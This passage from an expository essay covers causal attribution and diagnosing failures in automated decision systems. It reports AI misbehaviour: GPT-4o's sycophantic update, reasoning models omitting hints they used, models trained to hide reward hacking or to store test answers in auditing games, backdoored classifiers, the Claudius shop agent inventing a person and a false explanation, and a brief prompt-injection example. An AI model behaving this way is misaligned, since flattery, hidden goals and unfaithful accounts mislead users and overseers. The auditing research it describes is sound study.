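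Halpern doesn't claim to have found the right definition of a cause, and one of his examples shows why. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and a second dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Halpern says it is unclear which answer is correct, and that courts would typically want to count the second company as a contributor.

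### The investigator's choice of model

These verdicts all depend on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose the earnings and identity checks both use records from one matching program, and that program has confused the woman with someone else, as happened to the man whose disability benefit stopped. If the program had matched her correctly, neither check would have flagged her, and the fraud flag alone could not have stopped her payment. So the matching program passes the but-for test even though none of the flags does, and an investigator whose model begins with the flags will miss it.

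Including more variables can create the opposite problem. Anyone at the agency could in principle have noticed the mistake and restored the payment, so a model with a variable for every employee would make every employee's inaction a cause. Halpern gives the example of a patient who is assigned to one of a hospital's 100 doctors and treated by none of them. He and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are, and consider only changes that lead to a situation at least as normal as the real one. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and leave other doctors' patients alone, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

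The ranking gives investigators a lot of freedom. Halpern concedes that someone could dismiss any proposed cause by choosing a suitable ranking, though he thinks that laws, professional standards and research on how people judge causes narrow the choice. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling (2011)* accepts that judgements of actual causation are subjective. They needn't be arbitrary, because two investigators who disagree about the woman's payment can at least write down their variables and see whether they disagree about the facts or about what staff ought to have done.

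### How close each flag was to being decisive

The definitions so far only classify something as a cause or not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern also assign it a degree of responsibility. A cause's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

Removing the identity flag is enough to make the earnings flag decisive. That is one other change, so N is 1 and the earnings flag's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The identity and fraud flags also have a degree of 1/2. The three degrees add up to 1½, so they are not shares of responsibility. In Chockler and Halpern's example of an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree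 of 1.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the same number to measure fault tolerance, because a component with a degree of 1 can change the outcome by itself. The agency adopted its two-out-of-three rule for this reason. The rule protects claimants from one mistaken flag, but when all three flags are mistaken, it prevents an investigator from tracing the failure to any one of them.

They define "blame" separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. Suppose the earnings team believed that each of the other two checks would independently flag one in ten claimants like this woman. If exactly one also flags her (probability 0.18), the earnings flag's degree of responsibility is 1. If both do (0.01), it is 1/2. If neither does, her payment continues and it is 0. The team's blame is 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.185.

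If the team should have known that the identity check uses the same matching program and would repeat its mistake, the blame is much higher, even though the flags themselves are the same. The identity flag is then certain and only the fraud flag is in doubt, so the blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. This "blame" leaves out intentions and the other options a person had, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgements.

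Halpern himself calls the degree of responsibility naive. The measure counts every change equally, even if one is a routine correction and another requires rebuilding the fraud model. He considers giving the variables different weights, but someone would then have to choose the weights.

### Dividing the outcome into shares

If the agency wants to divide the cost of compensating the woman among the three teams, it needs shares that add up to the total. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, provides them. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications (2021)*, it was designed to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who created it together. Engineers now also use it to divide a model's score among the facts used to compute it.

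To calculate it here, imagine the flags arriving one at a time. The first flag does nothing, the second stops the payment and the third adds nothing. Three flags can arrive in six orders, and each comes second in two of them, so each gets 2/6 = 1/3. In general, if v(S) is the outcome when only the parts in the set S contribute, part i receives

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

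where n is the number of parts and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. For the earnings flag, only two sets make a difference, the identity flag alone and the fraud flag alone. Each contributes 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6, which again makes 1/3.

Equal shares can hide how the flags combined. The table shows how the measures change if all three checks flag the woman but the agency uses a different rule.

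| Flags needed to stop a payment | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility of each flag | Shapley value of each flag | Flags to correct before she is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Every flag | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two | None | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| One | None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 |

The Shapley value is the same throughout, because three flags with identical roles must split the total equally. It shows how to divide the cost of the failure. In this example, the reciprocal of the degree of responsibility is the number of flags an engineer would need to correct. The but-for test shows whether correcting one flag would have been enough.

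Responsibility is harder to divide when the outcome depends on chance. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving vehicles that collide at a snowy junction after neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash is therefore 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second does, 0.2 if only the first does and 0.12 if both do. Each vehicle's share is the average drop in this chance when it is switched to braking, either before or after the other. The first vehicle's share is (0.48 + 0.8)/2 = 0.64 and the second's is (0.08 + 0.4)/2 = 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither, because it is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

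The first vehicle gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who catches most errors would be more responsible for skipping a review than a colleague who catches few. This is a sensible way to decide whose review to insist on, but it seems an unfair basis for penalties. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration (2024)* raises a related objection, that Shapley shares may put more blame on those who contribute more to a joint task.

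*Shapley Revisited (2025)*, which concerns responsibility for the answers to database queries, argues that the axioms supporters sometimes use to single out the Shapley value, such as equal treatment of parts with identical effects, do not rule out other reasonable measures. The shares also depend on the choice of parts. If the agency divides the bill between the faulty matching program and the fraud model, the fraud team's share falls from a third to nothing, because the program could have stopped the payment without the fraud flag.

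### Is there a root cause?

Investigators often work backwards from a failure by repeatedly asking why it happened. The woman's payment stopped because two checks had wrongly matched her with someone else. The matching program ignored tax numbers, which caused the error, perhaps because the agency's contract with the vendor didn't require them. The contract may have left them out because a manager was rushing to meet a savings target. Any of these could appear in a report as the "root cause", depending on where the investigator stopped asking.

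In his influential book *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have both complex interactions, in which small failures combine in ways nobody anticipated, and tight coupling, in which one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because the design makes them inevitable sooner or later, even if they are rare. Blaming the last operator or the last broken part misses what made the accident possible. Adding a safety device can make matters worse, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest.

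Perrow would call the agency's system tightly coupled if the woman's payments stop overnight, and less so if staff must telephone her first. Critics of his theory pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. These examples suggest that good organisation can compensate for a dangerous design, but they don't show that there is a single root cause when the organisation fails.

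Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her framework, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), programs, staff, managers and regulators are controllers. Each gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on a model of the process it controls. An accident occurs when their combined controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. This can happen even if every component works as specified. Leveson argues that investigators tend to stop at an event that is familiar, politically acceptable to blame or something they know how to fix, and call it the root cause.

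Her method of accident analysis, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), is meant to prevent this. Investigators establish what was lost and which limits should have prevented the loss, then diagram how the controllers are connected. For each controller, they ask what it did, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, before recommending changes. In the woman's case, they might find that the fraud team had assumed the other two checks were independent, and that nobody was responsible for testing all three together.

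An agency can't repair everything, so someone has to choose where to intervene. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into the system's design, the context in which it worked and the agent's own errors in handling a task. When a cause could fit more than one category, the paper classifies it by which correction would be most useful. For example, if a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the developer can filter the agent's inputs better and the organisation using it can block such pages.

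This reply is right, but it means that investigators choose the root cause rather than discover it. The best place to intervene depends on what a change would cost, who has the authority to make it and how many other failures it would prevent, and none of these is a fact about what caused this failure. Correcting the matching program would help everyone whose records it confuses. A telephone call before each stop would also catch many unrelated mistakes, but would take staff time every month. CAST also ends in recommendations, so Leveson's disagreement with a conventional investigator is about how much of the system to examine before choosing what to change.

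### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that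 agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This kind of training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. For example, suppose an honest answer initially scores 1.0 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer still scores 0.6 points more after one change and 0.2 more after two, but after all three the flattering answer scores 0.2 more. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem, but removing any one of them from the finished update would make the honest answer score higher again, so each is a but-for cause.

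Now suppose each change is worth 0.6 points. One change leaves honesty ahead by 0.4, two put flattery ahead by 0.2 and three put it ahead by 0.8. As with the woman's three flags, no change causes sycophancy alone, and removing any one from the finished update doesn't stop it. Engineers who judged each change only by those two tests would conclude that none of the three was responsible. They would have to consider combinations of changes as well. Three changes have only eight combinations, but ten have 1,024, and each could require another training run.

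OpenAI's post doesn't describe any such tests, so the combined effect remains plausible but unproven. The company was also unsure about the role of memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which had built the model and had access to its training. A benefits agency that buys a model from a vendor would usually know much less.

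OpenAI's release process also contributed to the failure. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. An investigator could reasonably name the thumbs-up reward, the missing test or the decision to overrule the testers as the root cause. OpenAI later promised to include tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, which could also catch failures with different causes.

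The company didn't need to settle any of this to stop the harm. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day. The restoration removed every change at once, including any harmless ones.

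## What can be learned from the model that failed

OpenAI stopped the sycophancy by restoring an earlier version of the model, without establishing the cause. A benefits agency may have no good earlier version to restore, and it may have to tell a claimant why her payments stopped. The agency then has to examine the model itself, and what it can learn depends partly on why the model is hard to understand.

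### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. The simplest is secrecy, as when the contractor withheld details of its Danish welfare contracts from Amnesty International, though it presumably knew them itself. The second is lack of training. Most home-care recipients in Arkansas could not have understood the state's code even if the state had sent it to them. The third is complexity, which remains an obstacle even for a trained engineer with full access, because a large model combines facts in ways that don't resemble human reasoning.

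The philosopher Paul Humphreys described a stronger kind of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process opaque to people who don't know all the steps that matter to its result, and "essentially" opaque if human limits mean they could never know them. Large language models are plausibly opaque in this second sense. A model that uses 70 billion parameters performs about that many multiplications to produce one piece of a word, and a person checking one a second would need about 2,200 years. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, uses a looser version, in which the person responsible can't follow the steps in time. By that definition, a system can be opaque to a caseworker with a queue but not to an engineer who has a month to study it.

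Disclosure removes secrecy, but it helps people without technical training only if they can find an expert to read the material for them. Large models are also so complex that publishing their parameters does almost nothing to help people understand them. But an institution can also disclose what the model predicts, which past cases it learned from and what threshold staff apply, all of which are easy to understand. Anyone who knew that the American health-risk score predicted cost could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of illness.

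Schliesser worries most about how accidents will be investigated. Air-crash investigators work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to find what failed. When a language model is involved, he argues, they may establish that its output contributed to the accident but still not know which instructions or internal states produced that output. The tools below recover some of that information.

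### Running the case again

The engineer whose trained model matched a man with a stranger knew that the pair scored 0.93 and that the program accepts any score above 0.90. She can learn much more without looking inside the model. Suppose the two men share a postcode as well as a name and date of birth. She copies the records, changes one man's date of birth and runs the model again. The score is still 0.93. She restores the date, changes his postcode and gets 0.93 again. When she changes both, the score falls to 0.10.

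So for this pair, a shared name and either of the other two matches are enough. The agency should therefore also check people who share a name and a postcode but not a date of birth, such as a father and son in the same house, because their files may also include someone else's wages. She identified this group from the explanation for one man's file.

If she had changed only one fact at a time, she would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered. The but-for test can produce the same mistake. If there were many more facts, she could not try every combination. She also needs the version of the model that made the decision and the exact data it received.

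Language models add another difficulty, because the same input can produce different answers. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim in 30 runs out of 100, and in 20 out of 100 after an engineer deletes one sentence from the file. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it almost certainly wouldn't be if the same rates held over 1,000 runs of each version.

### Dividing a score among the facts

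Engineers have automated this kind of probing. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula g to the results. The formula gives each fact a weight, and LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where f(z) is the model's score for an altered copy z, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. A further penalty keeps the formula short. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), instead applies the Shapley value to the facts in a case. It takes the difference between the case's score and a reference score, usually an average over other cases, and gives each fact a share.

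Suppose the engineer uses both on the matched records and keeps the name fixed. If LIME multiplies a copy's importance in the fit by k for each changed fact, the best-fitting weight for each fact is 0.83k/(1 + k), where 0.83 is the drop from 0.93 to 0.10.

| Method | Date of birth | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one fact at a time | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, k = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| LIME, k = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
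| SHAP, compared with a pair that shares neither fact | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| SHAP, compared with a pair that shares only the postcode | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but the rows are answers to different questions. A different postcode would change nothing, but an engineer who saw only the row with 0.42 might expect it to lower the score to about 0.51, well below the threshold. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that practitioners often ran into conflicting explanations and had no principled way of choosing between them.

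These tools also work best when the reader can recognise the fault. Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them. LIME highlighted the snow, and many more of the graduate students in the study then named snow as a possible cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading cues in medical scans and pictures of dogs. Explanations often failed to reveal a cue that the user didn't already suspect, especially one that, like a slight blur, covered the whole picture and left no particular part to highlight.

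A dishonest vendor could defeat the tools on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that used race to score real people. The models also tested for the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP generate, and gave those copies innocuous scores.

### What a language model writes about its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, and this record can reveal the cause of a fault. One reader who replied to Schliesser had tested a safety filter on romantic stories, and the filter let them through. Its chain of thought showed that it had detected the attraction between the characters, but that its instructions covered only explicit sex. Anyone who wanted to block the stories would know to rewrite the instructions.

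The model's explanation can also omit what decided its answer. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim and cites a missing payslip, but the recommendation depended on an old note saying the claimant had been rude. An appeal about the payslip would not reveal the note's influence.

Researchers test for such omissions by planting the influence themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding a line that says a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, and check whether its reasoning reflects the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, ran similar tests on two models from early 2025. When the models used the hint, Claude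 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

Those percentages may overstate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt the model to look for evidence for one option, and the evidence it writes down might then determine its answer. Searching for the word "professor" can also lead to the opposite error, because a model may reach its answer without using the hint and then mention it in a final check.

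*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to find where in a model's reasoning a hint takes effect. The researchers restart the model many times from each of several points in its reasoning and record how the final answers change. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 35 per cent of the time when restarted after its third sentence and 80 per cent after its fourth. The fourth sentence then deserves a close look, whether or not it mentions a professor.

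Explanations can also help to expose deliberate tampering. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studied language models that classify texts and explain each choice, after attackers had corrupted their training. The attacks often changed the category without producing an explanation that fitted the text. This mismatch was a strong warning sign, but a weaker one when attackers also disguised the explanations. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates" and treats it as an open problem whether an explanation caused the decision. In the refused claimant's case, somebody can at least check whether the note about her rudeness affected the decision by deleting it and running the claim again.

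### Searching for a planted flaw

It is hard to know how often these tools miss the fault in a real failure, because nobody knows beforehand what the fault is. Auditing games solve this by planting a known fault. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score models during training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the flaw. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

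Human teams cannot play again once they know the answer, so later games mostly use AI investigators. The investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tended to get stuck on its early hypotheses, and did much better when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a 2026 game in which the investigator could use a new tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, into readable text. The target model had a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The table below gives Anthropic's success rates, as quoted by Machine Herald (2026).

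Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Game | Investigator | Success |
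|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Human teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, same game | One AI investigator | 13% |
| | Many, with findings pooled | 42% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI investigator without the activation tool | Under 3% |
| | The same with the tool | 12–15% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI investigator with ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| | The same with the best added tool | 58.0% |

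The rates aren't comparable across games because the targets and the rules differ. Within AuditBench, the best tool used a helper model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This tool didn't read the target's internals. Tools that did read them raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

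Investigators often failed to identify a hidden behaviour even when they had evidence of it. In one case, the model wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers. A tool that breaks activations into labelled features produced labels about the format of programming problems, which was a useful clue. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never tried the kind of task that would have revealed the behaviour.

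The activation-to-text tool's descriptions are also open to doubt. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activations, but Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the voice of its "internal monologue" comes partly from examples that another model invented. Critics also suspect that such tools may just rewrite nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested similar tools on twelve models that hinted at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. Copying can't explain that, although a tool could still guess the word from good enough hints.

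Results from models with planted flaws also depend on whether the flaws are really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their documented behaviour clearly enough to pass a predefined test. The paper's method then worked on all seven, which is impressive, though these models were chosen for having a clear flaw. The screening used smaller models than those behind AuditBench's main results, so it doesn't directly undermine the rates in the table.

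An agency running this kind of audit on its own model would have perhaps ten suspicions and nobody to confirm which was right. The audit would also look for a lasting tendency, which might not explain why the model refused one woman's claim on one day. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave clear traces.

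### Anthropic's shop

When one of its own models behaved strangely, Anthropic had much better access than an outside auditor would have had. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, stocked the shop's fridge.

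Claudius lost money, mostly for reasons that were easy to understand. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please.

The events of 31 March and 1 April were harder to explain. Claudius reported discussing restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier, then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that someone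 had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to normal.

Anthropic had built the model and had the agent's messages, notes and instructions. It identified somewhat deceptive aspects of the setup, such as telling Claudius that it was using email when it was using Slack. But the only complete explanation of the episode came from the agent itself and was false. Anthropic wrote that it didn't understand what had triggered the episode and that it wasn't entirely clear how the agent had recovered.

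Engineers might have narrowed down the cause by restarting the model many times from just before Sarah appeared, with and without the misleading details. They would have needed the exact text the model was processing at that moment. That text was only part of the history, because the full history was too long to process at once. The published account mentions no such test.

The second phase didn't settle the question either. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Anthropic switched to newer models, rewrote the instructions, added tools and kept adjusting the setup throughout. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, and a colleague that made merchandise. The shop began to make money, and the report describes no second identity crisis, but so much had changed at once that nobody could say which change had prevented one. Even the manager's effect is unclear. After it arrived, discounts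 fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic thought the business might have improved despite the manager.

Anthropic's published accounts stop at the second phase, but related tests continued. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom used up its $1,000 balance after buying a PlayStation, wine and a live fish. In a later simulation by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs. Simulations are better for diagnosis in one respect, because engineers can repeat them with a single change. But they can't reproduce everything that real customers will try in order to get free goods.

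### Would a person be easier to question?

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that with the right rules in place, algorithms can be easier to examine than people. A manager who rejects a job applicant may not know her own reasons, or may lie about them. An investigator can't erase her memory of the decision and have her judge the same applicant again with only the applicant's sex changed. The investigator can run that test on an algorithm in seconds, and can repeat it for every applicant on file.

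They also distinguish the procedure that trains a model from the model that then screens people. The screening model may be unreadable, but people chose the outcome it predicts, the facts it may use and the cases it learned from. An investigator can examine those choices, or retrain the model with a different outcome and see who would gain. This is a strong argument that complex models can still be diagnosed. Mullainathan and other researchers found the fault in the health-risk score without needing to read the model.

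Tests on people reveal less than tests on a model. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers made-up résumés with typically White or Black names, and those with White names got more replies. The result was good evidence of discrimination across employers, but it couldn't show why a particular manager rejected a particular person.

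Kenny Easwaran, a reader of Schliesser's essay, thought that much of the opacity in relying on language models also exists in relying on human experts. Another reader, D. S. Battistoli, replied that a ruler can at least send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did something, but no auditor can do this for a language model. Robodebt partly supports both views. One official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, so questioning people can fail badly. But investigators could read the legal advice, the draft emails and Colleen Taylor's warnings. Officials wrote these because they had to consult and persuade one another, and an agency that hands the whole task to one model may not produce such records.

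Kleinberg and his colleagues' argument depends on the investigator having extensive access. The investigator must be able to run the version of the model that made the decision, on any inputs they choose and as often as necessary. To examine how the model was trained, they also need the original training data, a record of what the model was meant to predict and the means to train it again. Somebody must have kept all this, and the law or a contract must let the investigator use it.

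An agency that rents a language model usually has much less. Another of Schliesser's readers, who works in operations research, pointed out that an ordinary predictive model is trained to answer one specific question, so people can judge it by how well it does that. A language model is trained to predict text, and its developer then adjusts it towards goals that customers can't see. The developer may also change the model without warning. The agency's investigators can still run a claim a thousand times with one sentence removed, which they could never do with a caseworker. Otherwise, they are in nearly the same position as the fourth team in the game by Marks and colleagues, and many commercial chat services don't offer the plain-text access that AuditBench's best tool needed.

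## Decisions that change the data, and systems that react to one another

Rerunning a claim with one sentence removed tests a model on a fixed case, so it won't reveal a feedback loop. For example, an agency may find fraud only where it sends inspectors, then use those findings to decide where to send them next. Faults can also arise from how several systems react to one another, and testing each system alone may not reveal them.

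### Two districts with the same fraud rate

Suppose 10 per cent of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts, North and South. By chance or old habit, the agency has 60 recorded cases in North and 40 in South. It divides its 100 monthly inspections in proportion to the records, so 60 go to North and 40 to South. On average, inspectors find six cases in North and four in South. The records are now 66 and 44, still a 60–40 split. The results match the forecast every month, so the agency has no reason to suspect that the districts are alike.

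If the agency instead sends all 100 inspections to the district with more records, North gains about ten cases a month and South gains none. After ten months, North has 160 records and South has 40, so North's share has risen from 60 to 80 per cent. The selective-labels problem repeats every month, and each month's missing cases distort the next month's plan.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the same problem in software that uses recorded crime to decide where police patrol. In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the recorded crimes, and each crime the officer finds there adds a record. If both areas have the same crime rate, the first area's share of visits settles at a random value from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records,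 so the officer could patrol indefinitely without learning that the rates are equal. With 60 and 40 starting records, that share averages 0.6 and usually falls between 0.5 and 0.7.

Any difference in the true rates makes the long-run result more extreme. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the model eventually sends the officer only to the area with the higher rate, although a proportional split would give that area about 52 per cent of the visits. But the shift can be very slow. If South's true rate were 11 per cent and it started with 40 records to North's 60, it would need roughly 54 years to draw level at 100 inspections a month. Over any period that matters to an agency, the starting records would mostly determine where the officer goes.

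The drift is much faster when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two Oakland neighbourhoods, giving each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Their estimates of drug use justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the busier neighbourhood, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

Reports from the public reduce the problem, because people can report a crime where no officer goes. If these reports track the true rates and count as much as the crimes officers find themselves, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the 10 per cent area 46.4 per cent of the visits, close to its proportional share of 47.6 per cent. A benefits agency that relies on tip-offs would meet the first condition only if people in North and South were equally willing to inform on their neighbours.

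### How random inspections expose the fault

The agency could notice the fault by dividing finds by inspections, since six out of 60 and four out of 40 are both 10 per cent. This requires a record of every inspection, including those that found nothing, which a database of fraud cases leaves out. Ensign and colleagues' repair also adjusts for how often each area is visited. Before updating the model, they discard a larger share of the finds from areas the officer visits more often. With a 60–40 split, they would keep 40 per cent of North's six finds and 60 per cent of South's four, which is 2.4 in each case.

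This repair assumes that inspectors choose claims in the same way everywhere. If North's inspectors open the most suspicious files and South's take whatever is on top of the pile, their success rates depend on how they chose the files as well as on how much fraud there is. The repair also can't help an agency that has stopped inspecting South altogether. Inspecting some randomly chosen claims from both districts solves both problems.

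However, it takes many random inspections to compare districts reliably. With 50 in each district, the agency should expect to find five cases of fraud in each, but it could easily find seven in one and three in the other by chance. A few hundred inspections would be enough to show that a fourfold difference in the records is false, but distinguishing a rate of 10 per cent from one of 11 per cent with even moderate confidence would take roughly 7,500 in each district. Random inspections also catch less fraud than well-aimed ones, so a manager with a savings target has a reason to cut them.

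### When a model fits the data it helped to create

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of predictions that influence what they predict. They call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. In symbols, the stable parameters θₛ satisfy

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ).

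Here θ stands for a model's parameters, and Z is one case, including what the institution knows about it and its outcome. D(θₛ) is the distribution of cases that results when the institution acts on the model with parameters θₛ. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about Z, E is the average over cases, and "arg min" picks the θ that minimizes this average. So if an agency uses a stable model, collects the results and retrains, it gets the same model back.

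A "performatively optimal" model has parameters θₒ that satisfy a slightly different equation:

θₒ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Engineers find the stable model by comparing all the candidates on the data that one model produced. To find the optimal model, they must judge each candidate on the data it would have produced, most of which they have never seen.

Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank whose high interest rates make borrowers more likely to default. Suppose such a bank has borrowers who are all alike, and 20 per cent of them default at the high rate and 8 per cent at the low rate. The bank charges the high rate whenever the predicted risk of default is at least 15 per cent. A model that predicts 20 per cent leads the bank to charge the high rate, and one that predicts 8 per cent leads it to charge the low rate, so both models are stable and both predict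 the default rate exactly.

If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default and 0 otherwise), the average loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first model and 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 for the second. The second model is better, but a bank that uses the first could retrain it every month and never find this out. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose own data can't refute its optimality. To find out, the bank would have to offer the low rate to some randomly chosen borrowers, for the same reason that the fraud agency needs random inspections.

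Even the optimal model may be a terrible policy, because the loss measures only prediction errors. Suppose the bank could charge a rate so high that every borrower defaulted. If a model predicted certain default for everyone and the bank responded by charging that rate, every prediction would be correct. The model's loss would be 0, making it performatively optimal, but using it would ruin both the borrowers and the bank.

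Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model close to the optimal one if the loss function is suitably well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The bank's 15 per cent threshold violates the second condition, since a tiny change in the prediction can raise defaults from 8 to 20 per cent. Many institutions act on thresholds like this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for continual updating also leads to stability, so a model that has stopped changing may only have reached a point where updating it on the data it influences no longer alters it.

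### The official account of the Flash Crash

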